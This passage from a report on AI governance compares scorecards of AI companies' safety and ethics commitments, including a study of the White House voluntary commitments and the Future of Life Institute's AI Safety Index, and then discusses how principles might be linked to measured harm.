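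OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple scored lowest, at 13 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The table shows the average score for each commitment.

| Commitment | Average score | Notable results |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Many companies passed because they make neither |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do |
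| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the US government |
| Testing models by attacking them | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every type of risk listed |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
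| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% or 23% | The paper gives both averages; they differ over whether Palantir scored zero or full marks |

The result on trust and safety teams fits what ethics staff said in interviews. To earn the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had enough resources or the authority to deal with risks. Fourteen of the 16 companies had not published enough to show this. Google earned the point partly because it had built trust and safety assessments into its launch process.

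A point can mean little, as Meta's case shows. Meta was credited with protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Yet in early 2024, well within the period the study covered, Meta's own safety staff were objecting to romantic chatbot characters under 18. A method based on a company's own publications cannot reveal such internal disputes. Wang and colleagues also credited a helpful step even when a company did something else that worked against it. They noted, for example, that Meta's encrypted messaging prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

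The researchers rejected some of the companies' own claims. Salesforce, for example, said its rewards programme for reporting security flaws met one commitment, but it got no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores. Membership may have helped, because the forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. But its members were also among the leading model developers, and several questions suited them better than they suited companies that mostly use other firms' models. It is impossible to tell from the scores what any company would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report this themselves.

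### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026 edition) relies more on expert judgement. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

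Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI (US), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France) all failed.

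The index mostly covers the most powerful models and the frontier safety frameworks that apply to them, so it is only a partial test of AI ethics principles. But it compares what companies say with what they do more directly than the White House study does. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to unilaterally pause development if their models approached a dangerous threshold. Some had made pausing depend on what their competitors did. Like Google when it revised its principles in 2025, these companies changed their commitments before they had to make a difficult decision to keep them.

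The reviewers also thought that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI sounded more reassuring in public than their companies' business decisions and positions on new laws justified. They criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", despite its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which it has upheld at great expense.

Much of the grading still concerns what companies disclose. Information sharing accounts for 10 of the 37 indicators, more than any other area, according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary. The highest grade in any area, a B+, was also for information sharing. No company got better than a C- for existential safety, which covers plans for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe. The experts could weight the indicators as they chose, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell exactly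 why one company scored higher than another.

Changes in rank are also hard to interpret. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework in that period, which may or may not have made its products safer. Companies can also improve the evidence by answering the institute's survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies did so for the first time in the December edition.

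OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took the top three places in both scorecards. This agreement is some evidence that the results do not depend on one method, but both scorecards drew heavily on the companies' own documents. Other organisations, such as the World Benchmarking Alliance, count how many large technology companies have published AI principles. Such counts can show how far the practice has spread, but a company can be included for publishing a single page.

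### Linking principles to harm

It would be better to test whether companies with strong principles and reviews cause less harm. Ahlawat and colleagues call for research into whether companies' ethics practices cause better outcomes, though such research is much harder than scoring documents.

Even if companies with AI ethics principles reported more incidents than companies without them, this would not show that the principles cause harm. Large companies are more likely to have principles, and they also have more products, users and journalists watching them. Some companies publish principles in response to a scandal, as Google did after Project Maven. Better monitoring can also raise the count, as it does in misuse reports.

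Researchers could reduce these problems by following the same companies over several years and counting incidents per user or per product. They would still have to separate the effect of the principles from the effects of new laws, better models and changes in press attention. A company could make that separation easier by phasing in its reviews, as in the trial proposed for training.

Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a company approves a product update that exceeds the limit on a bias measure. Companies could get this count from their own records, and those that already show fairness results in their testing platforms could probably do so with little extra work.
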